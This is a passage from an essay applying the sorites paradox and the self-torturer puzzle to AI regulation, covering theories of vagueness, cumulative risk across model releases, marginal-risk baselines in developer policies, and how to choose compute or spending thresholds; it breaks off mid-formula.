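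Serchuk and colleagues asked 243 students to rank four wordings of the step premise about heaps or wealth. Contrary to Weatherson's prediction, 63% ranked the "if" wording above the "not both" wording. But 67% preferred "not both" to an "either/or" version, though the logic of degrees makes those two equally true, so the students' preferences fit that logic only in part. The evidence is also indirect, because the students were asked which sentence best expressed the word's vagueness, and they could answer that without judging how true each sentence was.

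### A boundary that moves

Contextualists, such as Diana Raffman and Stewart Shapiro, think that the boundary shifts with the case somebody is considering. The official might work up the series, calling each model safe until the verdict changes at model 480. In Raffman's account, the change spreads backward, so if the interviewer returns to models 479 and 478, the official now says they need scrutiny too. The official never treats model 479 as safe and model 480 as unsafe at the same moment. Line 2 seems true because it holds for any two neighbors a person considers together. But the verdicts come from different contexts, so they cannot be joined into one argument from model 0 to model 926.

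The main objection is that this describes people without resolving the paradox. Even if nobody looked at the 927 amounts of computing, one could still ask which of them are safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the partial defense that what counts as a slight difference is itself a psychological matter. This defense works better for shades of blue than for FLOP, because each step in FLOP is exactly 1% no matter who is looking.

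Jason Stanley raised a more technical objection. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", "now" has to refer to the same time for both people. If vague words worked the same way, a speaker could say "if that is a heap then that is too, and if that is, then that is", and so on down the series, and the boundary could not move. Raffman replied that vague words are more like "big" in "that elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the standard changes partway through the sentence.

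Raffman later developed a different theory, in which a vague word has many permissible stopping places even within one context. For ballerinas, "old" might stop applying at 33, or 32, or 31.5. The choice is arbitrary, and speakers who choose differently make no mistake. Raffman contrasts such stopping places with a true boundary, which would bind everyone. A legal limit is supposed to bind everyone, but on this theory its authority to do so cannot come from the meaning of the word.

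Philosophers and logicians are still proposing solutions to the paradox. Tzouvaras (2026), in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, suggests that people never watch anything without interruption, and that things pass from one category to another in the gaps. This fits a man who goes bald over twenty years, but it is less clearly useful to an official with a printed list of AI models, who can see every model at once.

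### Accepting the conclusion

A few philosophers think the argument succeeds. They cannot accept every sorites argument, because the forward and backward versions contradict each other. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler therefore accept only those whose conclusion is that a word applies to nothing. On this view there are no heaps and no bald people, and nobody is rich or poor.

Unger drew similar conclusions about ordinary objects and people, arguing that removing one atom never makes the difference between existing and not existing. A. J. Ayer, crediting the point to David Wiggins, replied that one could equally well prove, by adding atoms one at a time, that Unger was identical with everything there is.

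Unger's view would not help a developer who hoped to use the sorites argument. If vague words apply to nothing, then no model is dangerous, but no model is safe either, so line 1 is false. A government would still have to decide which models to inspect and describe them in some other way.

Some people use a sorites argument to reject its own first premise. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, gives the example of an argument that if abortion is permissible just after conception, it is permissible a moment later, and so on until just before birth. Since it isn't permissible just before birth, the argument goes, it was never permissible. The AI version would be that allowing model 0 means allowing model 926, so nobody should build model 0. Asgeirsson objects that keeping the step premise and rejecting the first premise amounts to saying that nothing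 is ever permissible, which people who argue this way don't believe. Evidence about what people will do after the first step can still make a slippery slope argument a good one.

### How people judge a gradual series

All these theories have to explain why line 2 is so tempting, and it also matters how far people follow it in practice. Huang (2012), in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, gave forty native English speakers at Cambridge sets of seven pictures and asked them, for example, to choose the withered leaves. Each set had three clear cases, one borderline case and three clear non-cases, in shuffled order. Twenty answers came from a version with large differences between neighboring pictures, and twenty from a version with differences half as large.

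In the version with large differences, people chose the two clearest cases 93% and 91% of the time. They chose the third clear case 76% of the time, the borderline case 29%, and each of the rest less than 7%. In the other version, the rates for the first four cases were 95%, 88%, 61% and 38%. People stopped near the middle in both versions but disagreed about exactly where.

Huang concludes that smaller steps did not make people carry on longer. The figures don't quite support this, because the third clear case in the finer version was closer to the borderline. The pictures that appeared in both versions give a fairer comparison. People chose the borderline picture 38% of the time in the finer version and 29% in the coarser one, and the shared clear case 88% and 76% of the time, respectively. So smaller steps may have carried people slightly further. A series of seven pictures is also much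 shorter than one of 927 models. The experiment does show that people who sort a gradual series usually stop well before the end, whatever they might say about single steps.

Other researchers have tried to use such judgments to decide between the theories. Serchuk and colleagues recount that Williamson and three colleagues asked one group of Italian students for the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and the answers averaged 180 centimeters. They asked another group for the greatest height that makes it false, and the answers averaged 164. They found a similar gap when they asked about the average height of 30-year-old Italians, an exact number that most people don't know. Williamson's team took this as a sign that people treat "tall" as having an exact but unknown boundary.

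Serchuk and colleagues found a flaw in the questionnaire. It asked for the smallest height but had students complete a sentence that any sufficiently large height would make true, so a cautious student could give a larger height than the question asked for. When they asked Canadian students a clearer question, the gap disappeared for "old" and for "long", as applied to films. For "tall" it reversed, with averages of 167 and 174 centimeters. They don't count these results against epistemicism either, because they think supporters of nearly every theory could explain nearly any result.

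The order of the cases also affects how people classify them. In *Vagueness and order effects in color categorization* (2013), Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley describe two studies in which people classified squares from ranges between blue and green and between yellow and orange. The researchers were looking for a tendency to stick with the first color, but found the reverse. People were more likely to call a borderline square green if they had started from blue than if they had started from green. *Violation of Leggett–Garg Inequality in Perceiving Cup-like Objects and Cognitive Contextuality* reports that when people saw objects of gradually changing width, the order strongly affected whether they called the same object a cup.

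If judgments about AI behave in the same way, whoever chooses the order of the questions has some influence over where the answer changes. Someone questioned step by step from harmless models upward may draw the line in a different place than if the questions had started with the most dangerous ones. Going through the cases in both directions is a sensible precaution.

People also change their answers when the order stays the same. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, had sixty students decide twice whether each of 132 items belonged to a category, such as whether chess is a sport. The students often contradicted themselves, partly because they used different criteria each time. Something similar could easily happen with "safe". A person thinking about cyberattacks on Monday and loss of control on Tuesday might classify the same model differently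 without having moved the line on either risk.

Because people waver like this, psychologists often use probabilities to describe how small differences affect such judgments, as Égré, Ripley and Steven Verheyen explain in *The Sorites Paradox in Psychology*. An official might have a 99% chance of passing one model and a 98.8% chance of passing the next. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov propose something similar, which removes the need for a sudden change between neighboring models. But whoever administers a law still has to turn these wavering judgments into a decision to grant or refuse a license.

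### What logic leaves to lawmakers

Whichever theory is right, the objector cannot infer from the lack of an evident boundary that there is no difference between the two ends of the series. Epistemicists, supervaluationists, degree theorists and contextualists all assume that the ends differ, and try to explain why line 2 seems true anyway. Even Unger, who would refuse to call either model 0 or model 926 safe or dangerous, could agree that model 926 took ten thousand times as much computing as model 0.

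None of these theories of vagueness shows where a legislature should put a limit. An epistemicist believes in an exact boundary but has no way of finding it. A supervaluationist with 300 admissible lines has no reason to prefer any one of them. If truth comes in degrees, lawmakers still have to decide how true "this model is safe" must be before a developer can go ahead, and could as easily choose 0.9 as 0.95. A contextualist's boundary moves when an official looks closely at it, which makes it a poor basis for a law.

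A legislature can avoid the sorites paradox by replacing a vague word in a statute with an exact threshold. The rule "trained with no more than 10²⁵ FLOP" creates no paradox, because everyone can see which step breaks it. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell regarded vagueness as a defect and thought that logic applied only to an ideal, exact language. Most philosophers have given up on that view because nobody can do without words like "tall" and "old", but a statute can replace one vague word for one purpose. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov argue that rules for a gradual series are bound to involve arbitrary choices and that this causes no trouble for logic.

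A vague law can force a court to treat nearly identical cases differently. Asgeirsson describes an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time" and a court faces a row of defendants who are identical except that each has waited one day longer than the last. At some point the court must try one defendant and release the next. A fixed deadline would make the outcome predictable, but Endicott warns that a precise rule can be arbitrary in a worse way if it no longer reflects the reasons for having the law. By that standard, 10²⁵ FLOP would be a bad limit, however exact, if the amount of computing had little to do with which models were dangerous.

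## Adding up the steps: when each one looks worth taking and the whole series does not

Even if a legislature removes the vague words from a law, the objector can still argue for one more step. They might say that the next model will bring new medicines and a lot of money while adding very little danger, so somebody should build it. They can say the same about the model after that. This argument is about what each step is worth, so no definition will answer it. Someone could agree with it every time and still end up with a result they would have given up a great deal to avoid.

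### The self-torturer

The American philosopher Warren Quinn invented the best-known example in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, so close together that he can't feel the difference between adjacent ones. Each week he can try as many settings as he likes before the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays put or moves up one setting for $10,000. He can never move back down.

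Setting 1 feels the same as setting 0 and comes with $10,000, so he takes it. Setting 2 feels the same as setting 1 and comes with another $10,000. If he accepts every offer, then after about 19 years he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give all the money back to turn the device off. White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the pain could ruin his life without being extreme at any one moment, because it would never stop.

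The man's preferences are circular. He prefers every setting to the one below it, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Such preferences are irrational under standard theories of rational choice, yet most people would share each of them.

Quinn's story has only one person in it, so the problem can arise without competition. Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that even a perfectly united group can ruin its surroundings by polluting in steps that each do negligible damage. People often blame risky AI development on competition, since each company may want to slow down but fear that its rivals won't, but a company with no rivals, or a world government, could also go too far through a series of small steps.

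The 1% question is weaker than Quinn's offer in one respect. Each of Quinn's steps pays well and hurts very little, but training a model with 1% more computing makes it barely more useful as well as barely more dangerous. Shrinking the step until the danger is negligible usually reduces the benefit too. The puzzle fits whole new models better, because each can be worth billions of dollars.

### Whether any step is harmless

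One answer is that some of the steps must be bad for the man, whether he notices or not. The change from setting 0 to setting 1,000 is the sum of 1,000 smaller changes. If we write V(*n*) for how good his life is overall at setting *n*, then:

V(1000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1000) − V(999)]

If the left side is negative, at least one of the brackets on the right is negative too. The philosophy blog Philosophy, et cetera (2016) uses an argument of this kind to conclude that there is no real puzzle. The man should take the early offers, while the money still means a lot to him, and refuse once a step harms him more than the money benefits him.

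Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, suggest that keeping records could show that a step he can't feel still hurts him. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Since he describes the lowest and highest settings differently, the frequencies must change somewhere in between. He should treat such a change as evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even if he can't tell the two apart on any one occasion.

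Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and not about what he would say on other occasions. They also describe Barry, a man with mild back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and they will never ask him again. Surely he can accept. But if one of the self-torturer's steps is a bad deal in itself, then Barry should refuse whenever his pain is at that level. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this much harder to believe than that something is wrong with the standard theory.

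The same dispute arises when many people each take one step. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky borrows a case from Derek Parfit in which a thousand torturers each turn a victim's dial up by one setting. Each can say that the victim would have suffered just as much without them. AI companies can say something similar about their own models.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that the torturers are wrong. If we ask the victim at each setting whether he is in pain, he says no at 0 and yes at 1,000. His answer must therefore change between two neighboring settings, and Kagan concludes that those two settings feel different. For other cases he uses expected harm. If a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he sells 25, a customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an extra order of 25. The expected harm of buying one chicken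 is therefore one chicken's suffering.

Julia Nefsky replied that sometimes there is no such trigger. When a village overfishes a lake, there may be no single fish whose catch turns a healthy population into a collapsing one. She also compared the victim to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Once the current is close enough to the next reading, a disturbance in the machine could change the display at any moment, so the last tiny increase may not be what changed it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she added that even when an act might make a difference, the chance can be so small that it hardly counts.

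*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), an earlier post on the same blog, answers both examples. "Healthy" may be a vague word, but each fish people take leaves the population slightly less able to recover. Given the disturbance affecting the meter, there was some lowest voltage at which it would have changed, so one of the increases did matter, even if it wasn't the last.

Defenders of a line on AI can mostly avoid this argument. An imperceptible harm sounds strange because pain may be nothing more than what someone feels, but a risk can be real without anyone feeling it. A 0.5% chance that a model will cause a catastrophe counts against the model even if it never does any harm. Nefsky's point about tiny chances has some force for one customer among millions, but much less for the few companies that build the most capable models.

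### Choosing a place to stop

Quinn's own answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and stick to it unless he learns something he had not anticipated. This doesn't require any step to be harmful. If he decided on setting 300, that decision gives him a reason to stop there that he didn't have at 299.

Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be wrong with changing a plan to stop. Suppose someone plans to stop at setting 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. She has more money and feels no worse. The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued that a person who breaks the first plan should expect to break the next one too, and so to end up at the last setting. But that is a prediction about behavior, and it may be false of a sensible person. To know whether it holds for governments and companies, we would need to look at how well they keep their promises.

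White objects that a man who drifts to setting 1,000 without ever making a plan has clearly gone wrong, even though he has broken no resolution. White proposes judging him by the plans it would have been reasonable to make, whether or not he made them. By this standard, an AI company that never set itself a limit is still open to criticism.

Tenenbaum and Raffman instead judge the series as a whole. Their main example is writing a book. On any Sunday afternoon, reading one more newspaper article will not stop the author from finishing, but if she always reads one more, she will never finish. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even though none of the choices in it is. Given her project, she must work often enough, and she may put down the newspaper on a particular afternoon even though that afternoon's work isn't essential. Similarly, because the self-torturer's project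 is a life without too much pain, he may refuse an offer without showing that this particular turn of the dial would hurt him.

Andreou's more recent view is similar. According to Budolfson's *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (2024), Andreou thinks people sort outcomes into broad categories, such as terrible and fantastic, as well as comparing them in pairs. A rational person must end up in a good category when one is available, even though they will always prefer a neighboring option. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson says he would stop at £50,000 and an occasional ache in his arm, though he thinks £40,000 or £60,000 would also have been reasonable. He says governments should likewise keep their climate targets, even though they could reasonably have chosen slightly different ones.

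These views give the defender of an AI limit a good reply to "what is wrong with this particular model?" Perhaps nothing is wrong with it, and a society may still decline to build it because it has to stop somewhere. But Tenenbaum and Raffman only permit the man to stop at a given step and never require him to. A government that accepted their theory could therefore put off stopping every year without making a mistake in any one year, so someone would still have to decide when to stop.

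### Fifty small risks

When each step carries a known risk, we can calculate the total risk of the series. Suppose AI companies release fifty models, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.995 to the fiftieth power, or about 78%, which leaves about a 22% chance of at least one catastrophe. A person who would accept the 0.5% risk of a single release might well refuse the 22% risk of the whole series.

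The objector can fairly ask whether the risks are independent. At one extreme, there might be a 0.5% chance that all models of this kind are deadly, in which case the first release would cause the catastrophe. If the world survived that release, the other 49 would add no risk, so the total would be 0.5%. At the other extreme, at most one of the 50 models could be deadly, with a 0.5% chance for each, and the total would be 25%. So a good record with earlier models counts in the objector's favor if later models could go wrong only in ways that earlier ones would have revealed. This condition is least likely to hold when the new models can do things the old ones couldn't.

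The risk of each model may also grow. If a rule lets every new model be 5% riskier than the one before, then after twenty increases the latest model is about 2.7 times as risky as the original (1.05 to the 20th power). A starting risk of 0.5% would have grown to more than 1.3%, an increase the rule would not have allowed in a single step.

The steps can also become safer. Carlsmith (2026) writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that people need enough time at each stage of development to make the next stage safe. The same fifty models could therefore carry a lower total risk if companies released them over ten years instead of two and researchers used the extra time well.

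### When it makes sense to go step by step

Deciding one step at a time can still be reasonable if people can estimate the benefit and the danger of the next step, because they can stop when its expected loss exceeds its benefit. Budolfson notes that economists use the same reasoning to set limits on pollution. The first ton may be worth tolerating for what a factory produces, but as pollution builds up, each further ton eventually does more harm than the production is worth.

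The expected loss has to include everything a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose the world is worth 100 units today, every new model adds 1 unit, and every model has a 0.5% chance of destroying everything. The first model has an expected loss of about half a unit and a gain of 1, so it is worth building. But each success leaves more to lose. After about 99 models the world is worth 199 units, the expected loss from another model cancels out the gain, and development should stop. There is a best place to stop even though the models are all equally dangerous and equally useful. If the world had been worth 300 units to begin with, even the first model would not have been worth building.

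The rule does not guarantee a low total risk. In this example, somebody who followed it through 99 models would have accepted about a 39% chance of losing everything. A person who finds that unacceptable probably thinks the world is worth more than 100 times what a new model adds.

The economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to economic growth in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year, and society chooses how long to use it. Jones assumes that people today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI is then worth taking, because it brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6%. But as people get richer, they value extra goods less compared with staying alive. When a year of life is worth ten times a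 year's consumption, the gain and the loss are equal, and society should stop.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In one standard version, where doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, the ratio takes 40 years to rise from six to ten. By then people consume about 55 times as much as at the start, and they have run a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should never use the AI. Jones also considers AI that makes people live longer. People would then accept much larger risks, because they would be trading one risk of death against another.

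Jones's calculation assumes that someone can stop AI worldwide on schedule. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that builds on his work, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". His model also treats the yearly risk as known, although a small change in that risk can change the result from 40 years of AI to none.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, another extension of Jones's model, calculated how long a pause in AI development would be best. According to an August 2025 correction, the code had found a local optimum, the best choice among nearby ones, instead of the best overall. With the error fixed, some pauses were worthwhile. Step-by-step reasoning can lead to the same error, because comparing each step with the next finds the best stopping point only if things get steadily better up to that point and steadily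 worse after it. A one-week pause might do more harm than good even if a one-year pause would be worthwhile, because safety researchers need months to finish anything useful.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. If people have about 40 years left on average and would live another 1,400 after a successful launch, launching increases their expected lifespan as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%.

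That calculation only compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's fuller models let safety improve over time, so waiting can reduce the risk of catastrophe, though people die in the meantime. In a simplified version, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and another year of safety research would reduce it to 16%. The chance of success rises from 80% to 84%, a relative gain of 5%. If about 2.5% of people would die during that year, waiting is worth it. Later, a year of research might reduce the risk by only one percentage point, and then more people would die during the wait than the research would save. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, when he expects safety research to achieve the most.

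This result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, so the loss of all future generations doesn't enter the calculation. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that this is the correct point of view, or the one he would endorse overall. His conclusion would also change if other medical advances could greatly extend people's lives, because fewer of them would then die while waiting. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But anyone can redo the calculation from a different point of view, and giving weight to future people would favor waiting longer.

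Budolfson doubts that a self-torturer could find the best stopping point in practice, since nobody knows in advance what living with that much pain or that much money is like. He advises continuing until one can tell that one has gone slightly too far, and then stopping. That is sensible when going slightly too far does little harm, as in a game he uses for comparison, where the penalty for overshooting is $100. With AI, the first clear sign of having gone too far might be the catastrophe itself, so a line has to come earlier.

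### Comparing each model with the last

Some AI safety rules contain a series of this kind because they use marginal risk, which is the risk that a new model adds to that of models already available. This is often reasonable. If anyone can already download a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks, keeping a similar one off the market will not protect many people.

Each release changes what is already available. Suppose two companies may each release a model up to 5% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, and they take turns, using the full 5% each time. After ten releases each, the newest model is about 2.7 times as risky as the one they started from, even though neither company ever added more than 5% in a single release.

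Developers have written this reasoning into their policies. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar provision, but OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition helps only if OpenAI measures the increase from a baseline that doesn't depend on what its competitors do.

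A fixed baseline is a reference point that doesn't move when somebody takes a new step, so small changes add up. If no model may be more than 5% riskier than the original, then once one company releases a model at that limit, the next company can't add another 5%.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a baseline of this sort. Developers can do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not create materially different dangers, must not score higher on relevant tests beyond a negligible margin, and must have no known differences likely to increase the risk. The reference model must itself have gone through the full assessment, or have been on the market before the code came out. On a natural reading, a model that was tested less under this rule can't serve as the reference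 for the next one, so the negligible margins don't accumulate. The exception for older models is a weakness, since some never had a full assessment. But it matters less every year, because a new model that scores no higher than one from early 2025 is now far behind the most capable models.

Anthropic's 2024 policy also measured some changes from a fixed point, the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. It required a new assessment when a model was notably more capable than that one, which could mean a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If each new model had 30% more effective compute than the one before, and Anthropic compared it only with its immediate predecessor, the compute test would never require another assessment. Measured from the last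 assessed model, the fifth new model would have about 3.7 times the compute and the sixth about 4.8 times, so the sixth would require one.

After that assessment, however, the sixth model becomes the new reference point, and the counting starts again. If the assessors asked only whether each model was much more dangerous than the last one they had assessed, the series would continue in larger steps. They need to compare each model with a fixed standard, such as a capability threshold. A government may have good reasons to change that threshold, for example if defenses against cyberattacks improve, but it should have to decide to do so and explain why, and the threshold should not change automatically when another model is released.

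A fixed baseline limits how risky each model can be but not how many models there are. If companies released fifty models, each independently carrying the baseline risk of 0.5%, every one would pass, but the chance of a catastrophe would still be 22%. To keep the total below 5%, a regulator would have to hold each of the fifty to about 0.1%, or allow far fewer models.

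## Choosing where the line goes

A fixed standard has to be set at some exact point, and an objector can always ask why it isn't slightly higher. Judges have long heard the same complaint about ordinary laws. The best-known reply is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky charged a tax of 20 cents per $100 to record any mortgage that ran for five years or longer, and exempted shorter ones. The company had paid about $37,600 to record a thirty-year mortgage and sued to get it back.

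It won by five votes to four. The majority pointed out that two loans might be identical except that one was due in 60 months and the other in 59, and only the first would be taxed. Holmes replied that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity, and that any dividing point "seems arbitrary" when viewed alone, because it could nearly as well be a little to one side. But since there must be a line, and neither mathematics nor logic can fix it exactly, he thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

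Justice Louis Brandeis, who also dissented, listed laws that the Court had already upheld. One required inspections at mines with six workers but not at mines with five. Another covered hotels with 50 rooms but not 49, and a third barred sheep within two miles of a house but allowed them a yard beyond that. If the difference between 59 and 60 months were enough to invalidate a law, these laws should have failed too.

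The majority's better argument was that a loan's length might justify a larger tax on longer loans, but not taxing some borrowers and exempting others completely. This is an objection to any cutoff between taxed and exempt loans, so it would apply just as well at four years or six. Holmes answered it separately. He thought Kentucky could reasonably tax the large deals of the money market and spare needy people who had mortgaged their houses, and that a five-year cutoff was a fair way to tell them apart.

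Holmes was telling judges when to overrule a legislature, not advising the legislature itself. Limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP might both pass his test, and lawmakers would still have to pick one. He also assumed that there had to be a line, but sometimes a law can be written without one.

### Rules, standards and sliding scales

A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is settled before people act or afterward. Rules usually take more effort to write, because somebody has to work out the details in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because each driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable, and then the court has to decide. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

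Lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once, and the rule saves a little work each time someone applies it, so rules suit situations that come up often. By that reasoning, frontier AI is a poor candidate for rules, because only a few companies train the most capable models and each model differs from the last. A standard such as "take reasonable care that your model cannot help anyone commit mass murder" would spare lawmakers from guessing at details they don't yet understand.

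But a court decides what a standard requires only after somebody has acted, which is too late if the result is a catastrophe. A licensing office could apply the standard beforehand, though its officials would depend heavily on the developer, who knows far more than they do about the model and the cost of making it safer. A developer can exploit that advantage whenever officials have discretion. A rule, even a crude one, therefore seems better for deciding whether a training run may start.

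A third option is to make the consequences grow gradually. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in what somebody does brings a gradual change in what happens to them, and "bumpy" if a small change sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. Many American courts used to deny all compensation to accident victims who were even slightly to blame. Most states now reduce the payment in proportion, at least up to a point, so a victim who was 10% at fault loses 10%. If a jury overestimates the victim's fault by one percentage point, the victim loses an extra 1% of the compensation instead of all of it.

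Brandeis's opinion contains an example of a bump. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, an heir who received $10,000 paid 3% and kept $9,700. An heir who received $10,001 paid 4% on the whole amount and kept $9,600.96, so the extra dollar left the heir about $99 worse off. If Illinois had applied the 4% rate only to the part above $10,000, the second heir would have kept 96 cents of that dollar. The line would still have been at $10,000, but nobody would have had much reason to complain about it.

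Smoothness also differs from precision, as Kolber (2016) argues in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*. An income tax can be both exact and smooth. The American distinction between manslaughter and murder can depend on whether a killer's recklessness was "extreme", a vague standard that may nonetheless make a difference of many years in prison.

Lawmakers could smooth some AI rules in the same way. If a developer had to devote a fixed share of its training compute to safety tests, a model 1% larger would need 1% more testing, and the 1% question would have an easy answer. Tiered duties, with reports at one level and outside testing at a higher one, come fairly close to this. But a ban can't be smoothed, and neither can some safeguards. If a company protects only half of its copies of a model against theft, a thief can still get the model by stealing an unprotected copy.

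Kolber accepts that a sharp line is sometimes better because people have to apply it quickly. American police, for example, may arrest someone in public for a felony without a warrant. "Felony" is a rough guide to how serious a crime is, but an officer can remember it. Kolber worries more about choosing a cutoff without knowing what it is for. If a hundred women line up by height and somebody asks where the tall ones begin, nobody can answer sensibly without knowing whether they are going to reach a shelf or play professional basketball. Legislators should settle what happens at an AI threshold before they argue about the number, because a number that is sensible for a reporting duty could be far too low for a prison sentence.

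### What to measure

A rule also needs a proxy for danger, and the usual choice is training compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend that choice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that compute rises with a model's capabilities and risks and that outsiders can verify it. They would use it only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and which models to examine more closely. The safeguards would depend on the results of that examination, not on the amount of compute.

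The best-known criticism, Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, was published the same year. Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and is changing too fast, to support a fixed compute threshold. Small recent models often beat much larger old ones, as when Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

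Heim and Koessler share some of Hooker's doubts, since they also call compute an imperfect proxy and expect regulators to update the threshold. Hooker's evidence is a strong reason not to treat every model below a compute threshold as safe, but a weaker reason to drop a threshold that only determines who has to fill in a form, provided regulators have some other way to catch the models it misses. Bommasani and colleagues also advise against relying on compute alone, but still consider it the most attractive cost-based measure.

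Compute thresholds can miss a model in at least two ways. The first is through inference, the computing a model does when somebody uses it. Giving a model more time to work on a problem often improves the answer, so a model trained with less compute than the threshold can sometimes do better than one trained with more. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes any duty tied to inference.

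Specialized models are the other gap. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the paper argues that the Commission should do so for ESM3. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed the same worry by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one.

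Compute is also easier to measure than to verify. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators still rely on developers' self-reported figures. This matters little while crossing a line means more paperwork, but a ban would give developers a much stronger reason to lie about how much compute they use.

Some people would set the threshold for companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating any company that spends a very large amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. They argue that much of the danger comes from a company's overall behavior, including how well it guards its models against theft and what it does with models it never releases. Their test would also avoid disputes about whether later training and inference should count toward a model's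 total compute.

Spending is a much better measure than headcount, which Bommasani and colleagues rejected, because a company can hardly build a frontier model without spending heavily. Revenue, which California and New York use, is a weaker measure. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell, so a revenue test alone would have missed it however powerful its models were. Revenue does show who can afford to comply, so a law might sensibly use compute to decide which models need attention and revenue to decide which developers can take on the heavier duties.

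### Where to set it

Once lawmakers have chosen a scale, they have to pick a point on it without knowing where the danger begins, but they can still reason about the choice. Suppose each unit on the scale is a doubling of training compute, and AI becomes dangerous somewhere between 10 and 20, with every point in that range equally likely. The range covers roughly a thousandfold increase in compute. If the line is below the danger point, society gives up useful models, which counts as a loss of 1 for each unit between them. If the line is above the danger point, the loss is 9 for each unit between them.

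Let *p* be the chance that the danger point is already below the line. Raising the line a little has probability *p* of making the overshoot worse, a loss of 9 per unit, and probability 1 − *p* of allowing more useful models, a gain of 1 per unit. Raising it is worthwhile as long as 1 − *p* is greater than 9*p*, so the line should stop where *p* is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth. Since the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20, the line should stop at 11.

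If overshooting is only four times as bad as stopping early, *p* can rise to 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, and the best line is at 12. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best line is at 15, the middle of the range.

The example also shows how much the exact point matters. When overshooting costs 9 per unit, the expected cost of a line at *x* is:

(20 − *x*)²/20 + 9(*x* − 10)²/20

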